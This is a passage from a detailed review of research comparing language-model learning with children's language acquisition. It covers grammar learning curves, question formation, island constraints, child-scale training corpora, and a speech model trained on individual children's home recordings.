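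So at stage three the children were producing relative clauses, while the models were passing a test about verb endings, largely by a shortcut. Evanson and colleagues say that much work remains before drawing firm conclusions about the similarity. They also leave open whether the models' shared order reflects how common the constructions are in the text or how complex they are.

### Curves that rise, fall or stay flat

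Other researchers have followed models' grammar through training without comparing it with children's. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) trained several networks on about 3 billion words and recorded their accuracy on each of BLiMP's 67 sets during training. When two GPT-2 models of different sizes were equally good at predicting text, their scores on the 67 sets had a correlation above 0.9. A network's average score was nearly enough to predict which constructions it had mastered. The 5-gram models they tested did not follow this pattern.

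Some curves for individual sets rose steadily, some reached 100% almost at once, some stayed near chance, and others started high and fell almost to zero. Choshen and colleagues found that networks at the start of training resemble simple word-counting models, and a model that uses only the frequency of single words gets seven of the sets entirely right and eight entirely wrong. For example, one set pairs a correct "he" or "she" with an incorrect "himself" or "herself", so a learner that always chooses the more common word scores 100%. As a network begins to rely on context, it can lose this advantage before it learns the rule. A falling curve may therefore mean that the early score did not reflect knowledge of grammar.

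Three billion words is far more than any child hears, but learning curves also vary by grammatical phenomenon in models trained on less text. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) compares models trained on different amounts of English. Nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1 million and 10 million words, while constructions with "wh" words improved slowly up to 100 million. A 2024 study by Bastian Bunzeck and Sina Zarrieß, cited in *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025), also found that the shape of the curve differs between BLiMP phenomena.

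The timing was different in Chinese. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) reports on 705 checkpoints from models trained on 3 billion tokens. On most constructions, accuracy barely changed during the first 100 million tokens and then rose sharply. On many, it dipped slightly after 100 million and then recovered. The slow start may partly reflect the method, because a checkpoint at 100 million tokens comes from early in a long training run, not from a model that has finished training on 100 million tokens.

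An average score can rise while performance on particular constructions stays poor. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained the same GPT-2 design on 100 million and on 10 billion tokens of web text.

| BLiMP score | 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 67 sets | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Where "only" allows a later "ever" | 20.9% | 57.8% |
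| Quantifiers in sentences with "there" | 23.4% | 23.2% |
| "It's herself who Mary blamed" (not "who blamed Mary") | 37.2% | 36.2% |

Training on a hundred times more text raised average accuracy by five points but left accuracy on two of the weakest sets unchanged. The last row does not show that accuracy on that set first rose with more text and then fell again.

The order of learning also depends on the training text and on how software splits it up. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) found that models trained on speech to children learned verb meanings well before syntax, while models trained on written text learned the two closer together in time. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that word knowledge and grammar were closely linked in models that read pieces of words, and much less so in models that read single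 characters. The regularity that Choshen and colleagues found within English grammar may therefore not extend to language as a whole.

### Two rules for forming a question

To make a yes/no question in English, a speaker moves an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "can" or "has", to the front. "The child can sleep" becomes "Can the child sleep?" A learner who hears only questions like this could adopt either of two rules:

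- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it stands.

The rules give different results for "The child who has eaten can sleep". The first auxiliary, "has", belongs to the clause "who has eaten", which describes the child. The hierarchical rule produces "Can the child who has eaten sleep?" and the linear rule produces "Has the child who eaten can sleep?" Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang estimate that questions distinguishing the two rules make up under 0.1% of sentences in speech to children. This rarity makes yes/no questions a standard example in arguments from the poverty of the stimulus.

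Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested children on such questions in 1987. Children aged from three years two months to four years seven months formed 38% of them correctly, and older children, up to almost six, formed 80% correctly. Most of the errors followed the hierarchical rule. A child might say "Can the child who has eaten can sleep?", which puts the right auxiliary at the front but also repeats it in its original place. But a 2008 study by Ben Ambridge and colleagues found occasional errors that fit the linear rule.

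In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on their 8.5 million words of CHILDES. For each test sentence, they built six questions and checked which one a network assigned the highest probability. The table shows the six questions for the example above.

| Moved to the front | Left out of its old place | Question | Who tends to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
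| can | can | Can the child who has eaten sleep? | Adults |
| can | nothing | Can the child who has eaten can sleep? | Children, as an error |
| can | has | Can the child who eaten can sleep? | – |
| has | can | Has the child who has eaten sleep? | The networks, most often |
| has | nothing | Has the child who has eaten can sleep? | – |
| has | has | Has the child who eaten can sleep? | A learner with the linear rule |

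Only the first two rows follow the hierarchical rule throughout. Together they made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', less than the 33% expected from picking at random. The correct question was the second-rarest choice. It differs from the most common choice only in its first word, so to choose correctly a network has to connect that word with a verb six words later. The networks predicted unseen conversation better than a 5-gram model and did well on much of Zorro, so they were not poor learners in general.

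A second experiment trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs derived from real conversations. On new pairs of the same kind, they chose the right first word almost every time. When the linear and hierarchical rules gave different questions, the networks followed the linear rule more often. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they tended to move the same word regardless of its position. A test made only of ordinary questions would not have shown this, because both rules produce those questions correctly.

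Yedetore and colleagues think their results favour the view that a learner needs a built-in preference for hierarchical structure. They argue that transformers and LSTMs are the best available general-purpose learners of word patterns, so these models should have detected any clear evidence in the text. But the researchers acknowledge that some other general-purpose learner might succeed.

### From 10 million to 100 million words

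Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested whether more text would help. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, has 500 sentence pairs for each of nine types of construction, grouped into four phenomena that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar. Besides questions, these are:

- Islands, or parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "What did Anna laugh after reading?" is bad because "what" belongs inside the clause that begins with "after".
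- Binding, which determines whom "himself" and "herself" refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the pronoun must match "girl".
- "Wanna", which can replace "want to" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to win?"

The researchers trained transformers on mixtures of conversation, subtitles and simple written texts, with three models for each corpus size. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

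| Phenomenon | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Islands, average | 67.9 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| – clauses with "after" and similar words | 69.8 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 94.3 |
| – relative clauses | 43.3 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 65.4 |
| – clauses with "whether" and similar words | 90.7 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 |
| Binding, average | 53.4 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 73.1 |
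| – choosing the noun in the nearest clause | 59.4 | 74.9 | 83.1 | 91.1 |
| – choosing "dad" over "girl" in "the girl's dad" | 47.4 | 39.7 | 41.2 | 55.1 |
| "Wanna" | 64.9 | 61.5 | 75.2 | 92.1 |

More text helped with everything except questions. The average score for binding rose steadily to 73%, but the models nearly mastered one half of it and stayed close to or below chance on the other. The largest corpus, in the last column, also contains a different mix of text, with 62% written language compared with about a quarter in the others.

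At Frank's average rate, the younger children in Crain and Nakayama's study had heard about 21 to 31 million words, and the older ones 31 to 40 million. Over that range the children's accuracy doubled, while the networks' did not change. The networks were worse at forming questions from sentences with phrases such as "the man who the boy saw", in which the man is the object, than from sentences in which he is the subject. In this they resembled children, who understand such object clauses later and less reliably than subject clauses.

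Yang and colleagues then removed from the training text every sentence they could identify as direct evidence for the hierarchical rule, about 0.2% of the total. This made no consistent difference, with scores of 55.7%, 54.7% and 53.8% for the three smaller sizes. They conclude that networks can learn something about structure from indirect evidence in only 10 million words, which counts against the claim that a child's input is too poor to learn from without innate syntax.

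That conclusion is too generous for questions. A 5-gram model trained on the same filtered text scored 60.7%, 56.8% and 56.9%, better than the transformers at every size, although it cannot represent a main clause. A score in the fifties can therefore come from patterns among neighbouring words. The test is also easier than the six-way choice, because the wrong sentence in each pair follows the linear rule, not the mixture of rules that Yedetore and colleagues' networks chose most often.

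Yang and colleagues write that child-like text worked better than Wikipedia for question formation, but their accuracy figures mostly show the opposite. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored between 58.7% and 61.0% at all four sizes. GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, reached 78.7%, so the design can improve at this task, but only with far more text than a child hears.

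### Exceptions to islands

In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir published a harder test, which used parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement. A parasitic gap is inside a clause that would normally be an island, and it is acceptable only because the sentence has another gap. "Which letter did Anna burn without reading?" has a parasitic gap after "reading", which depends on the gap after "burn". In across-the-board movement, a question word can leave a pair of joined phrases only if it leaves both. "Who did Anna meet and Tom greet?" is acceptable, but "Who did Anna meet and Tom greet Sam?" is not.

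A learner that had simply stopped expecting gaps in certain places would reject the good sentences along with the bad. Bazin and colleagues note that Lan's team ran the tests on the CHILDES-trained networks from *How poor is the stimulus?*. According to Yang and colleagues, those networks failed to show sensitivity to these exceptions. Success on ordinary islands may also depend on the test. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed on two kinds of island under stricter scoring, though Yang and colleagues' own models did well on both.

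### Replies to the negative results

One reply is that the networks fail because the text contains too few of the relevant sentences. Renduchintala and Bhatia took the nine BLiMP sets on which their 100-million-token model scored below chance. For each set, they replaced 1% of the training text with generated documents containing about 3,000 examples of the construction. Eight of the nine scores rose, by 12 to 49 points, although two of these stayed below chance. Accuracy on sentences like "It's herself who Mary blamed" rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, and even 30 examples raised it to 72.3%. Llama-3, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on the same set.

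These gains show that the network can learn the patterns when they are frequent enough in its training data, but they are weaker evidence that it learns the rules, because the added sentences followed templates for the same constructions as the test. The reply is also weaker for questions. Yang and colleagues' 10-million-word corpus contained up to 3,000 sentences (0.2%) that favour the hierarchical rule, and keeping them did not help. The real number was probably smaller, because their filter was deliberately broad.

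Rozner and colleagues found that BabyLM models learn some uncommon constructions from ordinary text. They hid one word of a set phrase and measured the probability a model gave the missing word. GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, gave each word of "let alone" a probability of about 94% in sentences such as "He can't walk, let alone run", but gave the words of "much less" only 62% and 52% in the same use. "Much less" appeared more often in the training text, 765 times against 439 for "let alone", but only about 100 of those occurrences had this meaning. How often a phrase appears with the relevant meaning seems to matter more than how often its words appear together.

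Children may also use evidence that is missing from transcripts, such as intonation, what they can see and what the speaker means. Yedetore and Najoung Kim reported in 2024 that training transformers on meaning as well as form made them more likely to generalise hierarchically, and a 2023 study found that much longer training also helped. According to Yang and colleagues, most of the positive results on questions come from artificial data. These results make it plausible that a different training signal would help, but they don't show that the signal in a child's surroundings is enough.

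Changing the network can also change the outcome. Yang and colleagues tried three modifications based on ideas about children, using 10 million words of training text. They trained one model on strings of nested brackets before any English. They gave another the grammatical structure of its training sentences, produced by a parsing program. A third gave more weight to recent words at first and gradually took in more context, to imitate a growing memory. The model trained with parsed sentences did best on BLiMP and Zorro and had a small advantage on questions. Combining brackets with growing memory helped with islands, but no modification helped on every test. The parser supplies structure that a child would have to discover, so even a large gain from it would have supported the nativist side as much as the other.

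The tests for children and models also differ. Crain and Nakayama asked children to produce questions, a demanding task for a three-year-old, and other studies had children act sentences out with toys. A model only has to give the correct one of two finished sentences the higher probability. This makes the percentages hard to compare, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the models had the easier task. The types of error are better evidence than the scores. When they fail, children usually still move the main auxiliary, but the networks usually do not.

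### What an order of learning can show

A model may learn constructions in the same order as children simply because the same constructions are common in both kinds of input. Simple sentences are more common than nested ones, so a learner that relied only on frequency would learn them first. But an encyclopedia contains few questions and many relative clauses, so this learner would probably learn relative clauses before questions, the reverse of the order Evanson and colleagues found. Frequency therefore does not obviously explain all three stages. Researchers could test how much it matters by varying how often each construction occurs in the training text and seeing whether the order changes.

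A mismatch between the orders in which children and models learn sentence structure is more informative than a match, provided that the tests measure the same ability. If networks with different starting points learn structures in the same order but children learn them in another, the difference comes from the networks' design, their training text or the test, and researchers can vary each of these. They also need a reliable order for children, and theories disagree about what that order is. *A Computational Operationalisation of Competing Maturational Theories of Syntactic Development* (2026) describes a first attempt to compare such theories by building a grammar from data in stages.

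The comparison would also be stronger evidence if it covered more constructions. Friedmann and colleagues put three of their 11 constructions in the first stage and four in each of the other two. A random order of all 11 would respect those stages with a probability of 1 in 11!/(3! · 4! · 4!) = 11,550, compared with 1 in 6 for the three constructions that Evanson and colleagues used. But someone would first have to write tests for the other eight, because the existing benchmarks had nothing that matched them well.

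## Models trained on what children actually hear

If a model learns as children do, training it on the kind of language children hear should make its learning more like theirs. Researchers can test this because they control all of a model's input, which they can't do with a child. They train copies of the same network on different text and compare the results, a design some call controlled rearing. Replacing written text with speech to children, or putting simple text first, has mostly made little difference. The closest match to children so far comes from models trained on speech recorded in individual children's homes. Their vocabularies grew on nearly the same timeline as the children's, but the researchers had adjusted each model to fit its child.

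### Speech to children and simple text first

The 2025 BabyLM corpus contains much more of what children hear than the 2023 version did. According to Charpentier and colleagues, it has 29 million words from CHILDES, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, 8 million from British conversations and 1 million from the Switchboard collection of telephone calls.

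A model can do well without being trained mostly on speech to children. GPT-BERT won the 2024 BabyLM challenge with a corpus that was only about 10% speech to children. In 2025 Francesca Padovani and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on CHILDES scored about the same on BLiMP as those trained on Wikipedia. Feng and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment which suggested that models learn less from speech to children alone than from the BabyLM mixture, though it did not show why.

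These scores are a poor measure of how childlike a model is, because BLiMP measures agreement with adults. The order in which a model learns is a better test, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* found that models learn verb meanings further ahead of syntax when trained on speech to children than when trained on written text, so the kind of text can change the course of learning. But training on speech to children brought Ficarra and colleagues' models no closer to the ages at which children learn words.

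Changing the order of the text has not made a reliable difference either. Many BabyLM teams try curriculum learning, usually by moving from simple text to harder text. Charpentier and colleagues report that this approach was common again in 2025, but that the best results came from new network designs and training methods. The competition is a weak test of order because each team also chooses its own network and settings, and a small benefit could go unnoticed. A strict order from simple to complex may also not match what children hear, given Frank's point that parents don't usually adjust their language closely to the child's level.

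### A single child's recordings

CHILDES combines recordings from many homes, so a model trained on all of it gets a wider range of talk than any one child hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on what one child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life, provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

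The model has one network for images and one for words, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that a video frame and the words spoken at that moment get similar numbers, while frames and words from different moments get dissimilar ones. This resembles one theory of how infants learn words, in which a child who hears "ball" in many situations gradually links the word to whatever is usually in view.

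The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames and checking which frame it matched to the word. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 words, where guessing would score 25%. When they trained it on shuffled data, in which words were no longer paired with frames from the same moment, accuracy fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got 66.7%. The child-trained model scored only 34.7% on 64 kinds of object when tested with photographs of single objects on a white background, like those in laboratory experiments with infants.

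The model wrongly linked "hand" to pictures of sand because the adults mentioned the child's hands mainly when the child was playing with sand. An infant might avoid this mistake by following where a parent looks or points.

The result is good evidence that a learner can link some common words to things from very little input and with no built-in assumptions about word meanings. It is not a test of development, because Vong and colleagues evaluated the model only after training had finished. They also point out that the model trained repeatedly on the same material, learned from still frames and received speech that was already transcribed.

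### Twenty families compared

Feng and colleagues extended the idea to 20 English-speaking families in BabyView, a collection of home videos that young children recorded with head-mounted cameras. They trained separate models on each family's transcripts, on mixtures of families and on all the transcripts together (2.8 million tokens). They used two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT and trained every version five times from different random starting values. The table gives average results for the larger GPT-2. Guessing would score 50% on every test except word similarity, which is scored by correlation with people's judgements.

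| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (Zorro) | Word similarity | Properties of things (COMPS) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,094 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The family with the most text | 725,600 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Mixture of 20 families, same size | 734,234 | 56.6% | 0.04 | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| All the text from 20 families | 2,841,873 | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

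Grammar improved clearly with more text, knowledge of word meanings improved a little, and world knowledge did not improve. Mixing families made no consistent difference when the amount of text stayed the same.

The failure on meaning is less surprising when the training text is measured in days of a child's experience. At Frank's average rate, the average family's transcript holds about eight days of language, and the largest holds less than six weeks. All the families' transcripts together hold about five months, less than the age at which infants first show signs of recognising words. These models are "child-scale" in the sense that their text comes from children's homes, but they were trained on far less of it than a talking child has heard.

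For comparison, Feng and colleagues trained the same networks on up to 200 million words of TinyDialogues, conversations between children and caregivers that GPT-4 wrote. Scores on all four tests rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of text, and in 12 of 16 comparisons the slope differed significantly from the slope for the real recordings. Feng and colleagues suggest that the artificial conversations may be richer and more varied than real ones. However, the two ranges of text size do not overlap, since the smallest TinyDialogues sample had 10 million tokens, over three times as many as all the BabyView text. If learning is slow at first and speeds up after a few million words, the slopes would differ even if the two kinds of text were equally good.

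Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families had scores that differed by several points. Feng and colleagues tried to explain the differences using 175 features of the transcripts, such as the variety of word sequences and the number of questions. Several of the features that best predicted a model's score, including the number of words the child and the caregiver said, largely measure how much text there was. With 175 features and only 25 sets of training text, it is hard to separate the effect of the quality of a family's talk from the effect of its quantity. Chance differences between training runs were also often as large as the differences between families.

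Feng and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for checklist words with the ages at which children learn them. Word frequency predicted the ages at least as well as the probabilities did. But the researchers calculated those ages by pooling all the children's checklists. They did not test whether a model trained on one family's talk predicts the words that family's child learns, although recordings of individual families make that test possible.

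### The First 1,000 Days model

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Richness of Experience* for the eight children whose day-long home recordings the First 1,000 Days project has finished processing. They released a preprint in March 2026, and *Science* had published the study by early November. It is the strongest evidence so far that a network trained on a child's own input can develop as the child does.

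Each child has a separate model, which starts with random parameters and learns from sound instead of text. Its encoder learns a set of 512 sound units and assigns one to every 20 milliseconds of speech. Its decoder predicts the next unit from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. The training data do not mark words or phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of English.

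The model trains on the speech from the child's home in the order the family spoke it, one simulated day at a time. At the end of each day, it trains again on samples of earlier speech, mostly from recent days (replay). Daily speech rises from two hours in the early months to eight hours at 14 months.

After each simulated week, the researchers tested the model on the next week's speech, which it had not yet trained on. They counted a word as learned once the decoder correctly predicted its sounds in at least 15 places. For the children, they used monthly CDI checklists of the words each child understood.

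The eight models developed units corresponding to an average of 37.5 of the 39 English phonemes within about 12 to 15 simulated months. The researchers describe one child, whom they call Coral, in the most detail. Coral understood 97 checklist words at 12 months. Coral's model learned nearly all 649 checklist words by 24 months, at a pace similar to the child's, and had learned thousands of words overall by the end. On average, the models reached each successive tenth of the checklist within 22 days of the age at which the child was estimated to reach it.

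Success depended on replay. A model that trained on each day's speech only once, or up to five times in total, struggled to learn words. *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the *Science* version, adds that before the researchers introduced replay, Coral's model had not learned a single word by the simulated second birthday.

### How close the input was to the children's

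Because the home recordings were full of noise and echoes, Raviv and colleagues transcribed the speech by software and trained the models on a speech synthesiser's reading of the transcripts. The synthesiser used eight adult female voices for each home, with 30% of the speech in an imitation of the mother's. The synthetic speech keeps the words and their order but loses background noise, overlapping talk and the melody of real speech. Because transcripts of these recordings are unreliable, a model may also have received a clear sentence where the child heard a mumble from the next room.

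The researchers estimated how much speech each child hears by multiplying the hours in a timetable, which is the same for every child, by the number of words per hour in that child's home. They measured the hourly rates in 20-minute stretches of continuous talk, and these ranged from 2,670 to 3,806 words. At the median rate of 3,520 words an hour, a simulated toddler hears about 28,000 words in an 8-hour day, more than twice the average of 13,000 for children who wore recorders.

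The models need this much speech. When Coral's model got 30% of the daily speech, it learned 80 of the 649 checklist words by 24 months, and with 10% it learned none. Coral's full input was about 10 million words a year, so 30% is 250,000 words a month. That is two and a half times Frank's lower bound for children and a little under half of his average. Children aged 18 to 24 months understand 300 words on average, according to Vong and colleagues. Unless children who hear less speech than average fall very far behind, the model depends on the quantity of speech much more than children do, though more replay might make up part of its shortfall.

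The model also learns only the sound of a word. Coral's parents reported that Coral understood "ball", whereas the model learned to predict how "ball" continues once it has begun. The test gives the model some help, because the scoring program takes the start of each word from the transcript. Combining Vong and colleagues' approach with this one would add meaning, and Raviv and colleagues plan to add pictures and social context.

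### Prediction or fit

The researchers chose three settings separately for each child, and they used the child's own vocabulary record to do it.

| Setting | What it controls | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per hour of speech | How often training adjusts the model's parameters | The model makes about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words |
| Transition point | When the decoder begins to learn at close to full speed | The age at which the child understood about half the checklist |
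| Passes per day | How much the model replays | Whichever of 25, 30, 35 or 40 gave the best match to the child's progress |

This matters because the target is simple. The researchers summarised each child's record as an S-shaped curve with a fixed top of 649 words, so the children's curves differ only in two numbers, the age at the midpoint and the steepness. Three adjustable settings are more than enough to match two numbers, provided the settings influence the curve enough.

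The results are what one would expect from fitting. The models' midpoints match the children's closely, but the researchers had used the age at the midpoint to choose the transition point. They did not set the steepness directly, and it matches only partly, because the models began learning words a little late and then learned them faster than the children. The timing of the phonemes is also partly built in. The encoder needs roughly 100,000 updates for its sound units to settle, so the researchers had tied the settling to each child's fiftieth word.

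Some of the comparison also relies on extrapolation. Parents' reports of the words their children understood stop at 16 months, so the rest of each child's curve is an estimate, including Coral's 632 words at 24 months. For three of the children, the recordings supplied only 14 to 20 simulated months of speech, so the researchers extended the models' curves as well, and the last part of the comparison is between two estimates.

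Raviv and colleagues interpret the three settings as representing differences between the children, such as how quickly a child learns, and the recordings as representing differences in experience. If that is right, the study explains why children in different homes learn at different speeds. But Antipov reports that when all the models had the same settings, they learned at almost the same pace, while the children did not. The settings therefore seem to have explained most of the differences between the children, and the speech in their homes only a little. To show that the settings describe something real about a child, researchers would need to measure them independently, for example by relating the amount of replay to how the child sleeps.

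The match still reflects more than curve fitting, because the settings control when and how fast a model learns but contain no words. Everything the model learned about particular words came from the recordings. The same design worked for all eight homes, and it failed when the researchers removed most of the speech or the replay. Reasonable changes to the other criteria for counting a word as learned did not change the main results for Coral.

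Agreement on which words are learned first would be better evidence than agreement on how many are learned, because none of the three settings is specific to any word. Raviv and colleagues report strong agreement in the order in which nouns were learned, but the main text of the preprint gives no correlation and does not make clear whether the agreement is between models and children or among the models.

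### Whether the models speed up

These models' vocabularies grew along steep S-shaped curves, as children's do. This seems to contradict Frank's finding that word learning accelerates in children but not in language models. However, the study's design can produce such curves without any improvement in how the model learns.

Part of the steepness comes from counting a word as learned after 15 correct predictions, which can mimic acceleration just as a child's need for many encounters with a word can. If correct predictions come at random but at a constant average rate, the chance of having had 15 of them rises from 10% to 90% while the total amount of speech increases by a factor of about 1.95. The odds rise by a factor of 81, which gives

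κ = ln 81 / ln 1.95 ≈ 6.6

although this learner gets the same benefit from every hour.

The timetable steepens the curve further. If the daily amount of speech rises evenly from two hours at two months to eight hours at 14 months, then at 12 months the cumulative total grows by about 1.87% for every 1% increase in age. Measured against age, κ becomes about 6.6 × 1.87 ≈ 12, which is within Frank's range for children. The calculation is rough because a real model's rate of correct predictions changes during training, but it shows that a model could produce a curve like children's without sharing their learning mechanism.

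The researchers also build in some real acceleration. The decoder learns slowly at first, and they raise its learning rate around the age at which the child understood half the words on the checklist, because a child plausibly needs stable speech sounds before learning words. Children may speed up partly because of a similar change, since their brains mature too, but the researchers put this one in by hand and timed it to the child's record.

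The study is therefore compatible with Frank's result, which came from models trained without such a timetable. To compare the two directly, researchers could train the First 1,000 Days model with a constant amount of speech per day and a constant learning rate, then calculate κ from its surprisal. Any remaining acceleration would come from the learner itself.

### What replay adds

Raviv and colleagues based replay on sleep research, some of which suggests that sleep helps infants generalise the meanings of new words. Replay is also more realistic than a second epoch, because it uses only what the simulated child has already heard, mostly in the recent past.

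The amount of replay is much harder to defend. With 25 passes a day, a simulated toddler who hears eight hours of speech replays it 24 times, for a total of 192 hours, before the next day begins. The First 1,000 Days models make 25 to 40 passes, while the BabyLM organisers now allow only ten over a full-sized corpus, partly to keep training plausible for a child. A brain might replay experience faster than it happened, and might replay only fragments, but the study provides no evidence that children rehearse on anything like this scale.

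Replay may also help for a reason unrelated to memory. The preprint gives the total number of training updates as

updates = hours of speech × passes per day × updates per hour

Coral's model learned faster with more passes and also with more updates per hour, and both changes increase the total number of updates. Each update usually changes the parameters of this kind of network only slightly, so the network needs many updates to learn anything. To find out whether replay itself matters, researchers could train a model that gets each day's speech only once but makes as many updates as the model with replay. The main text reports no such comparison, and none with a model that gets the same speech in random order, so it is unclear how much the chronological order contributed.

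### What changing the input can show

Controlled rearing isolates the effect of language input better than studies of families can. Parents who talk more to their children may also differ from other parents in many ways, and researchers can't assign children to homes. If two copies of a model differ only in their training text and one consistently learns more, the text is the cause.

However, the conclusion applies only to that kind of model. A network may need 25 passes through each day's speech, but a child may learn from one hearing. Speech to children may also help children even if it helps GPT-2 no more than Wikipedia does, because children get more from it than a transcript contains. A model could also fail because it had too little data, as with the BabyView models, or because the test measured adult knowledge.

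A model's successes tell us more about children than its failures do, but only by showing that something can be learned from the input. Vong and colleagues' model shows that 61 hours of one child's experience contain enough information to link some words to things. The First 1,000 Days model shows that the words spoken in one home, read out clearly, are enough to learn most English phonemes and the sound of thousands of words. Neither result is much evidence about grammar, which Raviv and colleagues leave for future work.

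Researchers could test the model more strictly using the existing recordings from the eight homes. They could keep the settings they chose for Coral and train the model on the speech recorded in another child's home. If the model's vocabulary still grew like Coral's, the match would come mainly from the settings. If it moved towards the other child's curve, the speech would explain more of the match. Researchers could also choose the settings using a child's checklists up to 12 months, then have the model predict the words the child would understand between 13 and 16 months, which the parents have already reported.
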